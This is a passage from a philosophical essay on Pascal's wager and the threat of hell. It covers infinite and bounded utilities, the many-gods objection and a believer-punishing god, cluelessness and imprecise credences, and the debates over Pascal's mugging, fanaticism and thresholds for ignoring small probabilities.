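Hájek offers several valid versions of the wager, including one with surreal numbers and one with long-run averages. He then argues that none of them would satisfy Pascal, who thought that salvation was the best possible thing and wrote that "Unity joined to infinity adds nothing to it". With surreal numbers, if heaven is worth ω, adding one unit gives ω + 1, which is better, and ω² is infinitely many times better than ω.

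Pascal therefore faces a dilemma. If neither adding to heaven's value nor halving it changes that value, the coin toss is as good as wagering outright. If halving does reduce it, as in the repaired versions, then adding to it increases it, and heaven is no longer the best possible thing. Hájek sees no prospect of a value that shrinks when halved but doesn't grow when added to.

Jackson and Rogers reply that this is a problem for Pascal's theology, not for the repaired wager. The philosopher Michael Rota suggests that heaven could be the best thing possible for humans as they are, even if we can conceive of something greater. Hájek had considered a similar answer, that people have a limited capacity for enjoyment, and objected that God could have given them a larger one.

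The dilemma is much less damaging to an argument about hell. Someone can fear hell without believing it is the worst possible thing, and neither religion requires that belief. Jesus says that some servants will receive many blows and others few, and the Qur'an puts hypocrites in the lowest depth of the Fire. If some of the damned suffer more than others, most of them could be worse off than they are, so a measure of hell that can increase suits these doctrines better.

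Hájek has also suggested a version that keeps heaven at ∞ and sets damnation at −∞. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this version appears to be valid and lets salvation be the best thing conceivable. But it doesn't help someone choosing between two exclusivist religions, because each religion gives her a chance of ∞ and a chance of −∞, so the total for each is again undefined.

### Infinitesimal credences

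Oppy's main objection is that anyone who admits infinite utilities should also admit infinitesimal credences, which are greater than zero but smaller than 1 in any whole number, however large. He sees no good reason to allow values so large that adding to them makes no difference but rule out credences so small that taking part of them away makes no difference.

An infinitesimal credence can make the expected loss finite even when the loss itself is infinite. With surreal numbers, a credence of 1/ω in a loss of ω gives an expected loss of one unit, far below the burden of practising a religion. But a credence of 1/√ω gives √ω, which is still infinite. If the loss is plain ∞, Oppy thinks its product with an infinitesimal credence is undefined. We can divide the whole numbers into infinitely many groups of one, two or three, so infinity divided by infinity has no definite answer.

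Hájek's other repairs treat infinitesimals differently. One counts heavenly and earthly value separately and uses earthly value only to break ties, so even an infinitesimal chance of heaven outweighs any earthly good. Comparing long-run averages gives the same result, because the burden of a lifetime averages out to zero over eternity. Comparing running totals does not, because an infinitesimal share of hell never adds up to 100 units in any finite number of years, and the uncommitted person stays ahead for ever. Bartha's method doesn't cover infinitesimal credences because, as Oppy explains, it assumes that credences are ordinary numbers.

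Oppy's objection defeats the claim that any credence above zero is enough. It does not help a sceptic whose credences in the two hells are 2% and 1%, or even 1 in a trillion, since none of these is infinitesimal. To reach an infinitesimal credence by argument, she would have to be more certain that neither hell exists than any finite odds could express. Hájek thinks it plausible that no human really has an infinitesimal credence in God. Such credences make more sense for gods that nobody has any reason to believe in, because a limited amount of probability has to be divided among infinitely many of them.

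### What depends on the choice of repair

The table shows which option each repair favours. In the third row, God punishes followers of the wrong religion four times as severely as people with no religion. The extra severity must be more intense pain, since an eternal punishment cannot last longer.

| | Lowest chance of hell | Relative utilities | Surreal loss of ω | Running totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
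| Credences of 2% and 1%, equally bad hells | Christianity | Christianity | Christianity | Christianity |
| Credences of 1.5% each, equally bad hells | Either religion | Either religion | Either religion | Either religion |
| Credences of 2% and 1%, wrong religion punished four times as severely | Christianity | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Infinitesimal credences, equally bad hells | A religion | Not covered | Depends on the infinitesimal | Neither |

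In the third row the Christian has the lowest chance of hell, at 1%, but her hell would be four times as bad. With a surreal loss, her expected loss is 0.04ω + 100, which is larger than the uncommitted person's 0.03ω. The simple two-ticket rule doesn't reflect this because it ignores severity, which is a good reason to prefer one of the other repairs. If the doubter's generosity made hell 5% milder but no less likely, her expected loss would fall by 5% under the other repairs, as in the finite case, but the two-ticket rule would not count the improvement.

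For ordinary credences, all four repairs imply that the burden of practising a religion can only break a tie. In the finite case, the strongest remaining use of the many-gods objection was to divide Christianity into so many rival branches that none was worth joining. This no longer works when the loss is infinite. With the 200 branches of the earlier example, joining one lowers the doubter's chance of hell only from 3% to 2.99%, but that reduction, or even a reduction of one in a trillion, is then worth any finite burden, including giving up her marriage and her career.

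## What about a god who punishes believers?

A hypothetical believer-punishing god damns religious believers and spares the uncommitted. If such a god is probable enough, staying uncommitted is safer than joining any religion. His existence is the simplest hypothesis with that result. The rivalry between Christianity and Islam usually doesn't produce it, because a person who commits to neither risks both hells.

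The same threat can arise without a god. Jackson and Rogers borrow an example from the philosophers Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober, in which undiscovered laws of nature give atheists eternal pleasure after death and theists eternal pain. Nobody has evidence for such laws, but they are logically possible, so Jackson and Rogers give them a probability above zero.

Let *b* be the doubter's credence in a believer-punishing god whose hell is as bad as the Christian and Muslim hells. As before, the doubter's credence is 2% in exclusivist Christianity (*c*) and 1% in exclusivist Islam (*m*), hell is a loss of 1,000,000 units (*H*), and practising a religion is a burden of 100 units (*k*). A Christian now goes to hell if exclusivist Islam is true or if the believer-punishing god exists.

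| | Expected loss | *b* = 0 | *b* = 0.1% | *b* = 1% | *b* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | (*m* + *b*)*H* + *k* | 10,100 | 11,100 | 20,100 | 30,100 |
| Muslim | (*c* + *b*)*H* + *k* | 20,100 | 21,100 | 30,100 | 40,100 |
| Uncommitted | (*c* + *m*)*H* | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |

Becoming a Christian is better than staying uncommitted if (*c* − *b*)*H* exceeds *k*. When *b* is 0.1%, Christianity is ahead by 18,900 units. When *b* is 2%, the Christian and believer-punishing hells cancel out, and the burden of practice puts Christianity 100 units behind. The break-even value of *b* is 1.99% for Christianity and 0.99% for Islam. If hell is an infinite loss, becoming a Christian is better whenever *c* is larger than *b*, and a finite burden matters only when the two are equal.

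To defeat the wager, a sceptic therefore has to show that a god who punishes believers is about as probable as the god she is being asked to fear, not just that such a god is possible.

### Gods with evidence and gods without

Amanda Askell's *Common objections to Pascal's wager* considers evidence for and against a god who punishes believers. If God exists, he has not made himself obvious, and he has made people able to limit their beliefs to what their evidence supports. Perhaps he wants them to use that ability and rewards those who do. But people can also calculate expected outcomes, and perhaps he wants them to do that too. People have also long testified to gods who reward belief. Askell suspects that the evidence against a god who punishes believers is stronger.

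The two abilities roughly offset each other, so the choice depends on the testimony. No prophet has ever spoken for the believer-punishing god, but this is only weak evidence against him, since a god who rewards doubt has little reason to send prophets. The testimony for Christianity can still raise *c*. Suppose the doubter would give each god a credence of 1 in 10,000 if she had never heard of the New Testament, and thinks the New Testament is 20 times as likely to exist if exclusivist Christianity is true as if it is false. Her credence in exclusivist Christianity then rises to about 0.2%, while *b* hardly changes. Becoming a Christian would save her about 1,900 units for a burden of 100. If she thinks people would have written the New Testament whether or not it was true, the testimony is no evidence for Christianity and the two gods remain equally likely.

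William Lane Craig, a Christian philosopher, says that we can safely ignore alternatives such as Odin if they are improbable enough. This principle is risky for a Christian, because a sceptic can apply it to the Christian hell. It is also unnecessary, since a doubter can subtract *b* from *c* without ignoring either.

Jeff Jordan proposes considering only gods with a living tradition, which would exclude the believer-punishing god more directly. *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection* (Saka 2001) argues against this restriction and against George Schlesinger's appeal to the simplest religious hypothesis. Pasternack adds an objection that he also finds in Saka's work. Every religion is new at first, so Jordan's rule would have required the first Christians and Muslims to dismiss their own religions as inventions. A religion's age is at best a rough sign of whether evidence supports it.

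Lebens (2020), in *Pascal, Pascalberg, and friends*, agrees that earlier writers never justified dismissing exotic religions. But he argues that some people are blameless, or even praiseworthy, for ignoring all religions but one when they wager, so Jews and Muslims could wager on their own religions as Pascal did on Christianity. His argument is little help to someone with no attachment to any religion, and a person who is blameless for ignoring a danger can still be harmed by it.

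### Duncan's god who favours sceptics

Duncan thinks nobody can tell whether *c* is larger than *b*. The idea of a god who prefers doubters is old. Duncan quotes David Hume's *Dialogues*, where a character suggests that if God were offended by human folly, only philosophical sceptics would deserve his indulgence.

Duncan first rejects an "ambitious" version of the many-gods objection, which holds that any chance of a god who favours sceptics, however tiny, defeats the wager. This version relies on giving heaven infinite value, which makes every chance of heaven equally good. Duncan instead gives salvation a finite value so large that worldly goods hardly matter beside it. Christian belief is then the better bet if, for practical purposes, the Christian god is more probable than the god who favours sceptics. The gods in Duncan's argument annihilate the people they reject instead of tormenting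 them, but the condition is the same as *c* > *b*.

His own "modest" objection is that a responsible person cannot judge that this condition holds. He argues for it in four steps:

1. His moral argument against exclusivism, with the Halloween sweets, counts against both gods, so each has a probability of a small fraction of 1% at most.
2. Scripture favours the Christian god, but only weakly. The Gospels contradict one another in places, their authors were not eyewitnesses and wrote decades later, and other religions have scriptures and miracles of their own.
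3. Morality favours the sceptic-favouring god. Pascal addresses people who lack sufficient evidence for God, and among them a person who withholds belief is handling the evidence better than one who believes anyway. A god who rewards her is at least rewarding a virtue. It would be worse for a god to provide too little evidence for Christianity and then save only Christians.
4. Scripture and morality pull in opposite directions, and any difference between two such small probabilities is too fine for people to judge.

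The first step contributes less than it seems to. Suppose the moral argument divides both credences by 100, from 2% and 0.1% to 0.02% and 0.001%. The Christian god is still 20 times as probable as his rival, and the difference is still worth 190 units, which exceeds the burden of 100. Small probabilities can also be easy to compare. Two tickets in a lottery of ten million are clearly a better bet than one, although the difference is only 0.00001 percentage points.

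Duncan's conclusion therefore holds only if the moral advantage in step 3 is about as strong as the scriptural advantage in step 2. If scripture makes the Christian god 20 times as probable as his rival, moral considerations have to favour the rival by a factor of about 20. Duncan shows only that the sceptic-favouring god is "less preposterous", which might mean a factor of two. That would be enough if scripture is as weak as he thinks, but not if the doubter finds it moderately good evidence.

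Step 3 also assumes that the evidence for Christianity is insufficient. Exclusivists usually deny this. Duncan quotes Craig's claim that people reject Christ because they love "darkness rather than light", not because they lack arguments, and calls it grossly unfair to non-Christians. He also thinks it reveals a flaw in the wager, because exclusivism makes sense only if God has given people enough evidence, whereas the wager is for people who don't have enough. This is a serious problem for Pascal, who said reason could not settle the question. A doubter with a credence of 2% is in a better position, because she can think the evidence is probably insufficient and still allow some chance that she has misjudged it.

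Duncan considers the reply that a god might be morally imperfect, in which case moral arguments count neither for nor against him. He accepts that a sceptic-favouring god would then lose his moral advantage, but says a Christian-favouring god would lose the support of scripture, because no Christian worships a flawed god. This doesn't follow, because a flawed god could have inspired the New Testament and exaggerated his own goodness in it, and the book would then be evidence for him. No comparable testimony supports a flawed god who favours sceptics.

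### Can the wager exclude these gods by itself?

Pasternack tries to exclude invented gods without appealing to evidence or tradition. He proposes four constraints based on what a person must already assume to wager at all.

| Constraint | Example of what it excludes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The god treats the same choice in the same way | A trickster such as the Norse god Loki | Nobody can work out what a choice will bring |
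| The choice makes a difference | A god who saves everyone | There is nothing to gain by choosing him |
| The wagerer can trust her own reasoning | A deceiver who corrupts her arithmetic | Accepting him would undermine the calculation that recommends him |
| The universe is ultimately just | A god who damns good people for wearing the wrong slippers | Practical reason presupposes justice, according to Immanuel Kant |

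The believer-punishing god passes the first three tests because he is consistent, the choice matters and he doesn't interfere with people's arithmetic. He may also pass the fourth if he punishes people for believing without evidence, which is much less petty than punishing them for their slippers. Kant's view that happiness should match moral worth exactly creates more trouble for strict Christianity and strict Islam, because both send kind and honest outsiders to hell. Pasternack acknowledges a related dispute over whether Kant's idea of justice leaves room for Christian forgiveness. He claims only to have given critics the burden of testing each god they invent, not to have a complete rebuttal.

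Pasternack also excludes a god who forbids wagering, because nobody can sincerely wager on a god whose rule she breaks by doing so. Oppy takes such a god more seriously, imagining one who rewards virtue but, out of respect for reason and integrity, refuses anyone whose actions ultimately rest on a Pascalian calculation. Pasternack is right that nobody can win this god's favour by calculating, but a person could still lose it that way. Someone who stays uncommitted because that option comes out best in the table above is calculating too, so this god gives her no advantage over a convert who made the same calculation.

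### Bartha's stability test

Paul Bartha takes a different approach to the many-gods objection. According to Oppy, he sorts possible gods by whom they reward:

| Kind of god | Whom he rewards |
|---|---|
| Very Nice | Everyone |
| Nice | People who wager on him, and people who wager on some other gods |
| Jealous | Only people who wager on him |
| Indifferent | Nobody |
| Perverse | People who wager on some other gods, but not on him |
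| Very Perverse | Everyone except people who wager on him |

Bartha then asks which credences would survive if a person kept adjusting them in favour of the better bets. In each round, the person multiplies her credence in each god by the expected relative utility of wagering on him, then divides by the credence-weighted average of that utility across all her wagers.

For example, suppose she gives a Jealous god and a Very Nice god 50% each. Wagering on the Jealous god wins whichever of them exists, so it scores 1. Wagering on the Very nice god wins only if he exists, so it scores 0.5. The average score is 0.75. Dividing the Jealous god's score by this average and multiplying by her 50% credence in him gives a new credence of 67%. The next two rounds raise it to 86% and 98%, and so on towards 100%. Bartha accepts a set of credences only if it is stable, meaning that after any small change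 the adjustments lead back to it. He also requires it to remain stable when someone adds a new god to the list.

Full credence in a single Jealous god passes this test, so Bartha hopes that a person who accepts the rest of the wager can ignore the other kinds of god. In reply, Oppy describes two kinds of cartel. A perverse cartel is a group of Perverse gods who reward only one another's followers, and he suspects that it might pass too. A jealous cartel is a group of gods who each reward anyone who wagers on any member, like two religions that recognise each other's believers. In one of Oppy's examples, a doubter divides her credence equally among a Jealous god, a jealous cartel of two, a Very Perverse god and a Very Nice god. The adjustments move all her credence to the cartel. She can divide it between the two members however she likes, so the result doesn't meet Bartha's definition of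 stability, but Oppy sees no good reason to reject it for that.

The believer-punishing god is harder to fit into the scheme, because nobody worships him. As Duncan notes, someone who believed in a sceptic-favouring god would no longer be a sceptic. Oppy concludes that Bartha's rule doesn't apply when a god rewards people for something other than wagering on a god. If we stretch the rule by treating non-commitment as a wager on the believer-punishing god, he becomes another Jealous god, and the one with the higher initial credence wins. If *c* is 20 times *b*, the odds of 20 to 1 become 400 to 1 after one round and 160,000 to 1 after two. The test exaggerates the difference between *c* and *b* but doesn't help a doubter work out which is larger.

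A more basic objection is that Bartha's adjustments change credences because of what someone would gain from a bet, which isn't evidence that a god exists. A doubter who only wants to know how to act doesn't need to make these adjustments.

### No evidence or conflicting evidence

We are clueless when we have no idea which of two acts would have better consequences. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves distinguishes a simple kind of cluelessness from a complex kind. Her example of the simple kind is helping an old lady across the road, which delays other people by a few seconds and so affects which children are conceived and everything those children do. These effects need not actually cancel out, and their total probably grows as they accumulate. But the helper has no more reason to expect a better future from helping than from not helping. If the helper considers the two possibilities equally likely,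 the unforeseeable effects add nothing to the difference in expected value, and the helper can decide by the benefit to the old lady.

This reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, under which we should give equal credence to possibilities when we have no evidence favouring any of them. A well-known problem with the principle is that the credences depend on how we list the possibilities. If someone is about to take a book from an unseen shelf, we might list the colours as red and not red, and give red a credence of one half. Or we might list ten colours and give red one tenth. Similarly, if the options are a god who punishes believers and a god who punishes unbelievers, each gets half. If we divide the second into one god who saves only Catholics, one who saves only Baptists and one who saves only Sunnis, the believer-punishing god gets a quarter. We can't use indifference to set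 *b* until we have justified a particular list.

Cancelling works better when two hypotheses are mirror images. The natural mirror image of the believer-punishing god is a god who damns the uncommitted and spares believers of every religion. If the doubter's credence in this second god is *t*, becoming a Christian is better than staying uncommitted when (*c* + *t* − *b*)*H* exceeds *k*. If she has no evidence for either invented god, *t* equals *b* and they cancel, leaving the original condition that *cH* must exceed *k*. Merely inventing a god who punishes believers therefore doesn't help the sceptic, because anyone can invent his opposite.

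Duncan would deny that *t* equals *b*. He argues that the god who favours all believers is still morally worse than the one who favours sceptics, and lacks the scriptural support that an exclusivist Christian god has. But this argument relies on evidence and moral plausibility, so a doubter who accepts it is no longer reasoning from simple ignorance.

Complex cluelessness arises when there are reasons on both sides but no clear way to weigh them. Greaves thinks indifference doesn't apply to such cases, and that they are a real problem for people trying to do good. If Duncan is right about scripture and morality, comparing *c* and *b* is a case of this kind, and it would be a mistake to set the two credences equal just because they are hard to compare. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness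 is a bigger problem than she believes. If so, even the mirror-image gods may not cancel as neatly as they seem to.

### Credences without exact values

A doubter who can't weigh the evidence may have no exact credence in either god. One way to represent her uncertainty is with the set of credences that her evidence allows. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) describes a version by the philosopher James Joyce, in which the set is like a committee whose members each have exact credences. If every member expects one act to turn out better than another, she must prefer that act.

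Suppose *m* stays at 1%, while *c* can be anything from 0.5% to 3% and *b* anything from 0.01% to 1%, in any combination. For the member least favourable to Christianity, with *c* at 0.5% and *b* at 1%, a Christian's expected loss is 5,100 units greater than an uncommitted person's. For the most favourable member, with *c* at 3% and *b* at 0.01%, it is 29,800 units smaller. Since the members rank the options differently, Joyce's rule doesn't require the doubter to prefer either one.

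The two options aren't tied, because removing the whole 100-unit burden of practice would still leave the committee divided. If they were exactly equal, any small improvement to one would decide between them. The rule also helps the sceptic less than she may have hoped, because it removes the calculation's case for joining a religion without giving her a reason to stay uncommitted.

The result changes if she can compare how likely the two gods are, even without exact numbers. Suppose she is sure that *b* is never more than a tenth of *c*, although *c* could be anywhere from 0.1% to 3%. Even under the least favourable member, with *c* at 0.1% and *b* at 0.01%, Christianity's expected value is higher by 800 units. So vague credences defeat the wager only if the doubter also can't say that *c* is larger than *b*.

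*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) uses a more cautious rule, which judges each act by its worst expected result. If a bet pays 100 when a ball drawn from an urn is red, and nobody knows the mix of colours, the rule values the bet at 100 times the lowest possible probability of red. For the first committee, the Christian's highest expected loss is 20,100 and the uncommitted person's is 40,000, so the rule recommends Christianity. If the highest value for *b* were also 3%, the losses would be 40,100 and 40,000, and the rule would recommend staying uncommitted. So for a doubter with the same ignorance, one rule can leave the choice open while another gives a definite answer, and philosophers have not agreed on which rule to use.

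### Many muggers

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) extends the many-gods objection to finite stakes. In its version of Pascal's mugging, the mugger claims to have magical powers and offers a reward instead of making a threat. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep his word, so the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss in return for Pascal's wallet, which contains 10 livres. The expected gain is 100 days of bliss.

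A stranger then points out that someone else in the alley might give Pascal the same reward for refusing to pay. Pascal had not thought of this because the mugger had mentioned only what might happen if he paid. Pascal now finds the two possibilities equally likely, so they cancel out and he keeps his wallet.

Hiller and Hasan don't recommend ignoring small probabilities in general. A single car journey has only a slight chance of making climate change worse, but it is more likely to do harm than good, so the driver should count that risk. The chance that the mugger will knock Pascal out in any given quadrillionth of a second is also tiny, but stepping back reduces it in every such instant. Neither risk is cancelled out by an equal chance of the opposite effect.

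The mugger can reply that he has given his word and the others in the alley have not. Hiller and Hasan answer that a being with such powers would have little need for a wallet, so demanding one is evidence that he lacks them. This is plausible, but Yudkowsky's warning about finite stakes still applies. If paying were even 1% more likely than refusing to bring the bliss, the difference would be worth one day, and the mugger could make it as large as he liked by promising more. Hiller and Hasan accept that Pascal should perhaps pay if the two sides are not equal, but they think he has no reason to favour either side, which makes this a case of simple cluelessness.

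The same reasoning works against a preacher who threatens us with a hell he has just made up. We have no reason to think obeying him is safer than disobeying him, so the possibility of hell for disobeying is cancelled by an equal possibility of hell for obeying, however terrible he makes the threat. This reasoning fails against the Christian hell if history and testimony make that hell even modestly more probable than a hell for believers. A sceptic who accepts that they do needs another reason to ignore it, such as that its probability is too small to act on.

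## Must a very small chance of a very large loss be acted on?

Suppose the possible hells don't cancel out, so joining a religion would lower a doubter's overall chance of damnation. She may still say the chance is too small to act on. Every rule philosophers have proposed for ignoring tiny chances has strange results, and so does never ignoring them. But a doubter who gives hell a 2% chance doesn't need to settle that dispute, because a rule that let her ignore a chance that large would also let her ignore dangers that almost everyone guards against.

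### Two muggings

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. One arrow means an ordinary power, so 3↑3 is 27. With two arrows, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. With three, it is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below it, and with four it is vastly larger still.

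The problem arises because such a huge number takes so few symbols to write. Some formal rules for setting credences assign a lower probability to claims whose shortest descriptions are longer. Adding an arrow barely lengthens the description but makes the death toll vastly larger, so the expected loss can grow without limit. Yudkowsky worried that an AI following such a rule would pay the mugger. He himself would not pay, but he admitted that he could not satisfactorily explain why.

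In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, which Hiller and Hasan extended with a rival in the alley, the mugger has forgotten his weapon and has to bargain. He offers to bring back double the money tomorrow, and when Pascal doubts him, he raises the reward until it outweighs the doubt. Pascal hands over his wallet. Hájek and Jackson point out that any stranger in a crowd might have the same powers as the mugger, so by the same arithmetic Pascal should go around offering people his wallet.

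Pascal's wager relies on an infinite reward, so a critic can attribute its odd results to infinity. Both muggings use finite numbers, as the hell argument does when hell is a loss of 1,000,000 units. But the mugger can choose his number after hearing Pascal's credence, so no credence above zero protects Pascal. Christianity and Islam, by contrast, described their hells long before the doubter worked out her credences, and their claims rest on more than one man's word.

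One reply to the mugger is that his threat becomes less believable as it grows. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes a suggestion by the economist Robin Hanson. Hardly anyone can be in a position to decide the fate of 20 quadrillion people, so Pascal's chance of being in that position may be only about 1 in 20 quadrillion. Multiplying the two numbers gives an expected loss of about one person. The objection is that this rule would also make us absurdly sure that people alive today can't affect the climate for the trillions who may come after them.

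Hanson's suggestion does little to weaken the hell argument in any case. Under exclusivist doctrine, everyone is in the same position, with one soul to lose, so a doubter could accept the doctrine without thinking herself unusually important.

### A chain of small trades

Fanaticism is the view that any probability, however small, of a large enough outcome outweighs a modest outcome that is certain. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) discusses it in terms of gains. A donor with $2,000 can save one person from malaria for certain, or fund research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>. Wilkinson finds choosing the research counterintuitive, but argues that denying fanaticism is worse.

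The hell argument depends on the equivalent view about losses. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) states this as the view that, for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse. If that is true, a doubter with any ordinary credence above zero should take on the burden of a religion, provided hell is bad enough.

The simplest argument for fanaticism uses a chain of small trades. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on her deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, and she accepts because the deal seems good. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by another 0.1%. After 50,000 trades she holds a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> happy years that is almost certain to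 fail, and she dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas say the same puzzle arises with suffering. In the table, each step multiplies the years of misery by ten and their probability by 0.999.

| Step | Years of misery | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10<sup>1,000</sup> | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10<sup>10,000</sup> | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10<sup>50,000</sup> | About 1 in 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

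Each prospect seems worse than the one before, because it involves ten times as much misery and only a slightly better chance of escape. If each really is worse, the last is worse than the first. A person should then accept a guaranteed year of misery to avoid a risk of about 1 in 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> of far greater misery, which is what fanaticism implies.

Anyone who rejects that conclusion must reject one of two assumptions. The first is that "worse than" carries over from step to step. Without it, a person could find each of 50,000 prospects worse than the last and still prefer the final one to the first. The second is that, at every step, a large enough increase in misery outweighs a slightly lower probability. Beckstead and Thomas call rejecting this second assumption timid. At the step where it fails, a timid person would let her sentence grow from a thousand years to a trillion, or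 to any finite length, in return for a 0.1% cut in its probability.

### Events that nobody can change

Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism creates further problems. Suppose someone thinks that a large enough prize would make a one-in-a-billion gamble better than saving one life for certain, but that no prize would make it better than saving 1,000. If we multiply both the prize and the number of lives saved in the first comparison by 1,000, she no longer prefers the gamble, although the odds and the relative sizes of the payoffs are the same.

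She could avoid this by saying that the gamble is never better than even the smallest certain gain, however large the prize. But then there must be two almost identical probabilities, somewhere between one in a billion and certainty, where an astronomical prize at the lower probability is no better than a trivial prize at the higher one.

His most surprising argument relies on uncertainty about ancient history. Suppose a donor judges her choices by the total value of everything that ever happens, and is very unsure how good or bad life was in the ancient Indus Valley. She has to choose between a small certain gain and a tiny chance of a vast one. For any total she would like the world to reach, the small gain makes the difference only if the world would otherwise fall just short. The vast gain, if it comes, would also make up for vastly larger shortfalls.

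If her uncertainty about history is spread widely enough, the enormous range is so much more probable than the narrow one that this makes up for the tiny chance of the gain. The gamble then gives her a better chance of reaching any given total, so she should take it. But if she rejects fanaticism, she wouldn't prefer the gamble once she learned what happened in the Indus Valley, whatever it was. She would have to take it now while knowing that enough archaeology would change her mind.

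This argument is strong against a donor who adds up all the value in the world, but it has less force for a doubter who is worried only about herself. The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that maximising expected value works well over many repeated gambles, whereas each of us has only one short life. Wilkinson accepts that this seems a good reason to avoid fanaticism in choices about our own lives. He thinks it is a weaker reason in moral choices, because so many people make them that even long shots eventually succeed.

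Wilkinson's reply applies better to malaria research than to missions. Research projects can succeed or fail separately, so funding thousands of them makes some success likely. Missions meant to save people from hell all depend on exclusivist Christianity being true, and if that is false, sending more missionaries won't save anyone from the hell it describes.

### What fanaticism costs

Fanaticism has its own paradoxes. One involves a gamble with a 1/2 chance of losing 2 units, a 1/4 chance of losing 4, a 1/8 chance of losing 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. The gamble is therefore worse than any finite loss, including every loss it could produce. The player would be relieved by any result, because it would be better than the gamble itself, and she could know this before playing.

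This is the St Petersburg gamble with losses in place of gains. Beckstead and Thomas show that a fanatic can't escape such cases by giving up expected value, because someone can construct a similar gamble for any fanatical theory. They also show that fanaticism about finite outcomes leads to an obsession with infinite ones, so a fanatic can't keep infinity out of the argument by calculating only with finite numbers. If a one-in-a-trillion chance of some long but finite hell is worse than a lifetime of religious practice, then so is the same chance of an endless hell.

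Since both accepting and rejecting fanaticism have serious costs, it is reasonable to look at how particular ways of rejecting it would treat hell.

### Ignoring small probabilities

The oldest proposal is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. Beckstead and Thomas trace it to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. Its recent defenders include Monton and Nicholas Smith. According to Wilkinson, Smith argues that people have limited time and can't calculate with perfect precision, so any sensible rule must allow a margin of error. On this argument, if we may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, we may also ignore those with a probability very close to zero.

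Wilkinson replies that the new rule would also need a margin of error. If we may ignore any probability below one in a million, then we may ignore one slightly above it, and by repeating the argument we could ignore everything. Smith's principle may not help the doubter anyway. Wilkinson thinks Smith prefers a version in which the threshold varies from choice to choice and, when there are finitely many outcomes, is lower than the probability of each. On that version, a doubter with a short list of possible hells would not be allowed to ignore any of them.

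With a fixed threshold, whether we may ignore a risk depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Suppose a doubter ignores any outcome with a chance below 1 in 1,000. A 2% chance of the Christian hell is well above that. But if she divides that hell into 200 equally likely versions that differ slightly in the heat of the fire, each has a chance of 1 in 10,000, and she may ignore them all, even though their combined chance is still 2%.

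Beckstead and Thomas fix this by considering the probability of an outcome *or anything worse*. All 200 fires then count together, so the risk is 2% again. Their version uses outcomes in the extreme tails only to break ties. However, a small difference in probability near the threshold can still matter a great deal. If the threshold is one in a million, a hell with a probability of 0.99 in a million is no worse than a stubbed toe with a probability of 1.01 in a million.

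The repair also leaves open which choices we should group together. Someone who crosses a road every day without looking might have a 1 in 200,000 chance of serious injury each time. If she ignores risks below 1 in 100,000, she need never look, although her chance of injury over fifty years is about 9%. The same can happen with religious practice. Suppose each day of a forty-year religious life removes an equal share of a 2% risk of hell. The same threshold lets a person ignore the 1.4 in a million or so that one day removes, but not the 2% that all forty years remove.

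A defender of thresholds can answer that we should judge whole policies, so the doubter should treat forty years of practice as one choice. That seems right for both the road case and the religious one, but it leaves open how many acts a policy should cover. A donor who has a one-in-a-million chance of saving somebody could judge her gift alone, or as part of a campaign by a million similar donors that would save one person on average.

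People who ignore small probabilities are also easy to exploit. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* imagines a friend who treats any chance of 1 in 20 or less as zero. You offer to roll a twenty-sided die, paying him a penny if it shows 1 to 19 and collecting a huge sum from him if it shows 20. He treats the chance of a 20 as zero, so he keeps playing until he loses everything. If his threshold were smaller, you could use a die with more sides. Hájek and Jackson report a related argument by Petra Kosonen that discounting small probabilities exposes people to a series of bets on which they are certain to lose money.

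All this makes it hard to justify any exact threshold, though it doesn't prove that we should give a mugger five dollars. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?* notes that people have debated how to respond to such cases far more than where to set the threshold.

### Putting a limit on the loss

The other main alternative is to limit how much any outcome can count. Decision theorists call the number that represents an outcome its utility, and utility is bounded if it has upper and lower limits. If hell can't count as a loss of more than *L*, the mugger gains nothing by making his threat more and more extreme.

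A limit on how bad a loss can be also fixes the break-even credence, however terrible hell is said to be. Suppose the limit is *L* and the burden of practising a religion is *k*. For joining to be worthwhile, the doubter's credence in a hell that joining would help her avoid must be more than *k*/*L* higher than her credence in an equally bad hell that joining would send her to. If *k* = 100 and *L* = 1,000,000, the difference must be more than 1 in 10,000.

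If she gives exclusivist Christianity 2% and has no believer-punishing god to subtract, her net credence is 200 times what she needs.

An upper limit on the value of happiness has some appeal, because people may eventually have all the good things they can use. Beckstead and Thomas are more sceptical of a limit on how bad suffering can be, since each additional year of a bad life seems no less bad than the last. If a loss can't exceed 1,000,000 units, and a million days in hell reaches that limit, then a doubter who is certain to spend a million days in hell should swap this for a 99% chance of an endless hell. The swap lowers her expected loss from 1,000,000 to 990,000 units. Once she has reached the limit, she also has no reason to avoid further torture.

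A limit on the total badness of the world causes a different problem for the altruistic version of the argument. If trillions of the dead are already in hell, the world may be so close to the limit that rescuing one more person hardly matters. If hell is nearly empty, the same rescue matters a great deal. A missionary would then have to consider how many ancient Egyptians were damned before deciding whether to help her neighbour. She might even put most of her effort into a plan that would work only in the unlikely event that hell is nearly empty.

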